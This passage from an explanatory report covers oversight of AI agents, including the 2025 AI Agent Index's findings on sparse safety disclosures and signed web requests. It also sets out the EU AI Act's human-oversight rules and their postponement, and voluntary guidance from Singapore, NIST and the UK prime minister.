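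Websites that agents visit have a similar problem, because an agent's request can look like one from an ordinary browser. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's agent addresses this by attaching a cryptographic signature to every web request, along with a label naming chatgpt.com. A website can check the signature to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's agent. The signature doesn't identify the user behind the request, so a website that suffered damage would still need OpenAI's records.

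*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents. Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources, as of 31 December 2025. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Most of the agents don't tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI, and ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

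The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and that 23 had no information on outside testing. Developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most products depend on a chain of companies, from the model maker to the business using the agent, in which "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

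A maker may have run tests without publishing them, and the researchers didn't test any agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index is almost a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more about their agents. Even so, a customer choosing among these products at the end of 2025 could usually find out what an agent did, but seldom how safely it worked.

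### What do the rules require now?

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they should be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it is closer to Anthropic's position than to a demand for constant sign-off. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

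*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) finds that the Act assumes human oversight is effective. The tester study gives some reason to doubt this assumption, at least where oversight means clicking through prompts.

The requirement also applies only to high-risk uses, which leaves out many agents. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and migration among the high-risk areas, and hiring is also one. Once the rules apply, they would normally cover an agent that rejects job applicants overnight, but not one that repairs the shop's code or answers its customers.

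The oversight duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products as a safety component must comply from 2 August 2028.

Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that systems already on the market before the deadline don't have to comply unless their makers significantly modify them, though those that public authorities use must comply by 2030. Companies update agents constantly, so they are likely to argue about whether a new model or tool counts as a significant modification.

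The amendment left other duties in place. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the Act's transparency rules generally apply from 2 August 2026. They include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, so an agent that answers the shop's European customers should already be identifying itself.

Official guidance elsewhere is voluntary. Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and check that approvers still pay attention. In February, the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for agents and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions.

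The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November and called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
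- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham is mainly concerned with AI that improves itself without human direction, but the guardrail about stepping in would also apply to a coding agent that merges its own changes. It would again require that people be able to intervene, rather than that they approve every action. President Trump rejects international guardrails. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his September post saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, a month before the EU's oversight rules are due to take effect.
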